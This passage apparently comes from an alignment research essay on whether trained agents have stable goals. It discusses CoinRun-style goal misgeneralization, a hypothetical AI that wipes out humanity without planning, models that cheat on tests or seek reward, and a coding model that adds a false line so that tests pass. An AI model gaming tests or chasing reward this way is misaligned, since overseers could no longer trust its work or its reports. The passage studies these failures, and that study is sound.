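An agent can do organised harm without intending it. If the CoinRun agent had controlled a delivery vehicle, it might have driven skilfully past every customer to the end of the road, even though its training gave it no reason to avoid them. The post on convergent rationality describes an extreme hypothetical AI that is so well adapted to conditions on Earth that it wipes out humanity without a world model or any planning.

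Experiments support the modest version of this claim well. The extreme version is speculative, and the theorems on world models count against part of it, since an agent that succeeds at many long and varied tasks must contain a lot of information about its world. The theorems do not rule out a specialist that does great damage in one way, as a virus does. Developers who look only for bad intentions in a model's reasoning could miss either kind of agent.

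Competent behaviour is also poor evidence of a stable goal. Someone who tested the Alice-and-Bob model after training, but only on A questions, would have found it willing and fairly accurate and wrongly predicted how it would treat B questions. A model that cheats on tests may likewise have no goal beyond passing them. According to the follow-up post on the behavioural selection model, such a model is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, whereas a model whose goal is reward could find new ways to get it as the model becomes more capable.

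Trained agents may have stable goals, since Brown and Young's agents ranked even unfamiliar objects fairly consistently. Developers could learn more about the coding model's goal by changing what its actions achieve. For example, they could tell it that a test is faulty and that the grader will ignore the result. Adding the false line would then no longer serve the goal of getting reward, but it would still serve the goal of making tests pass.
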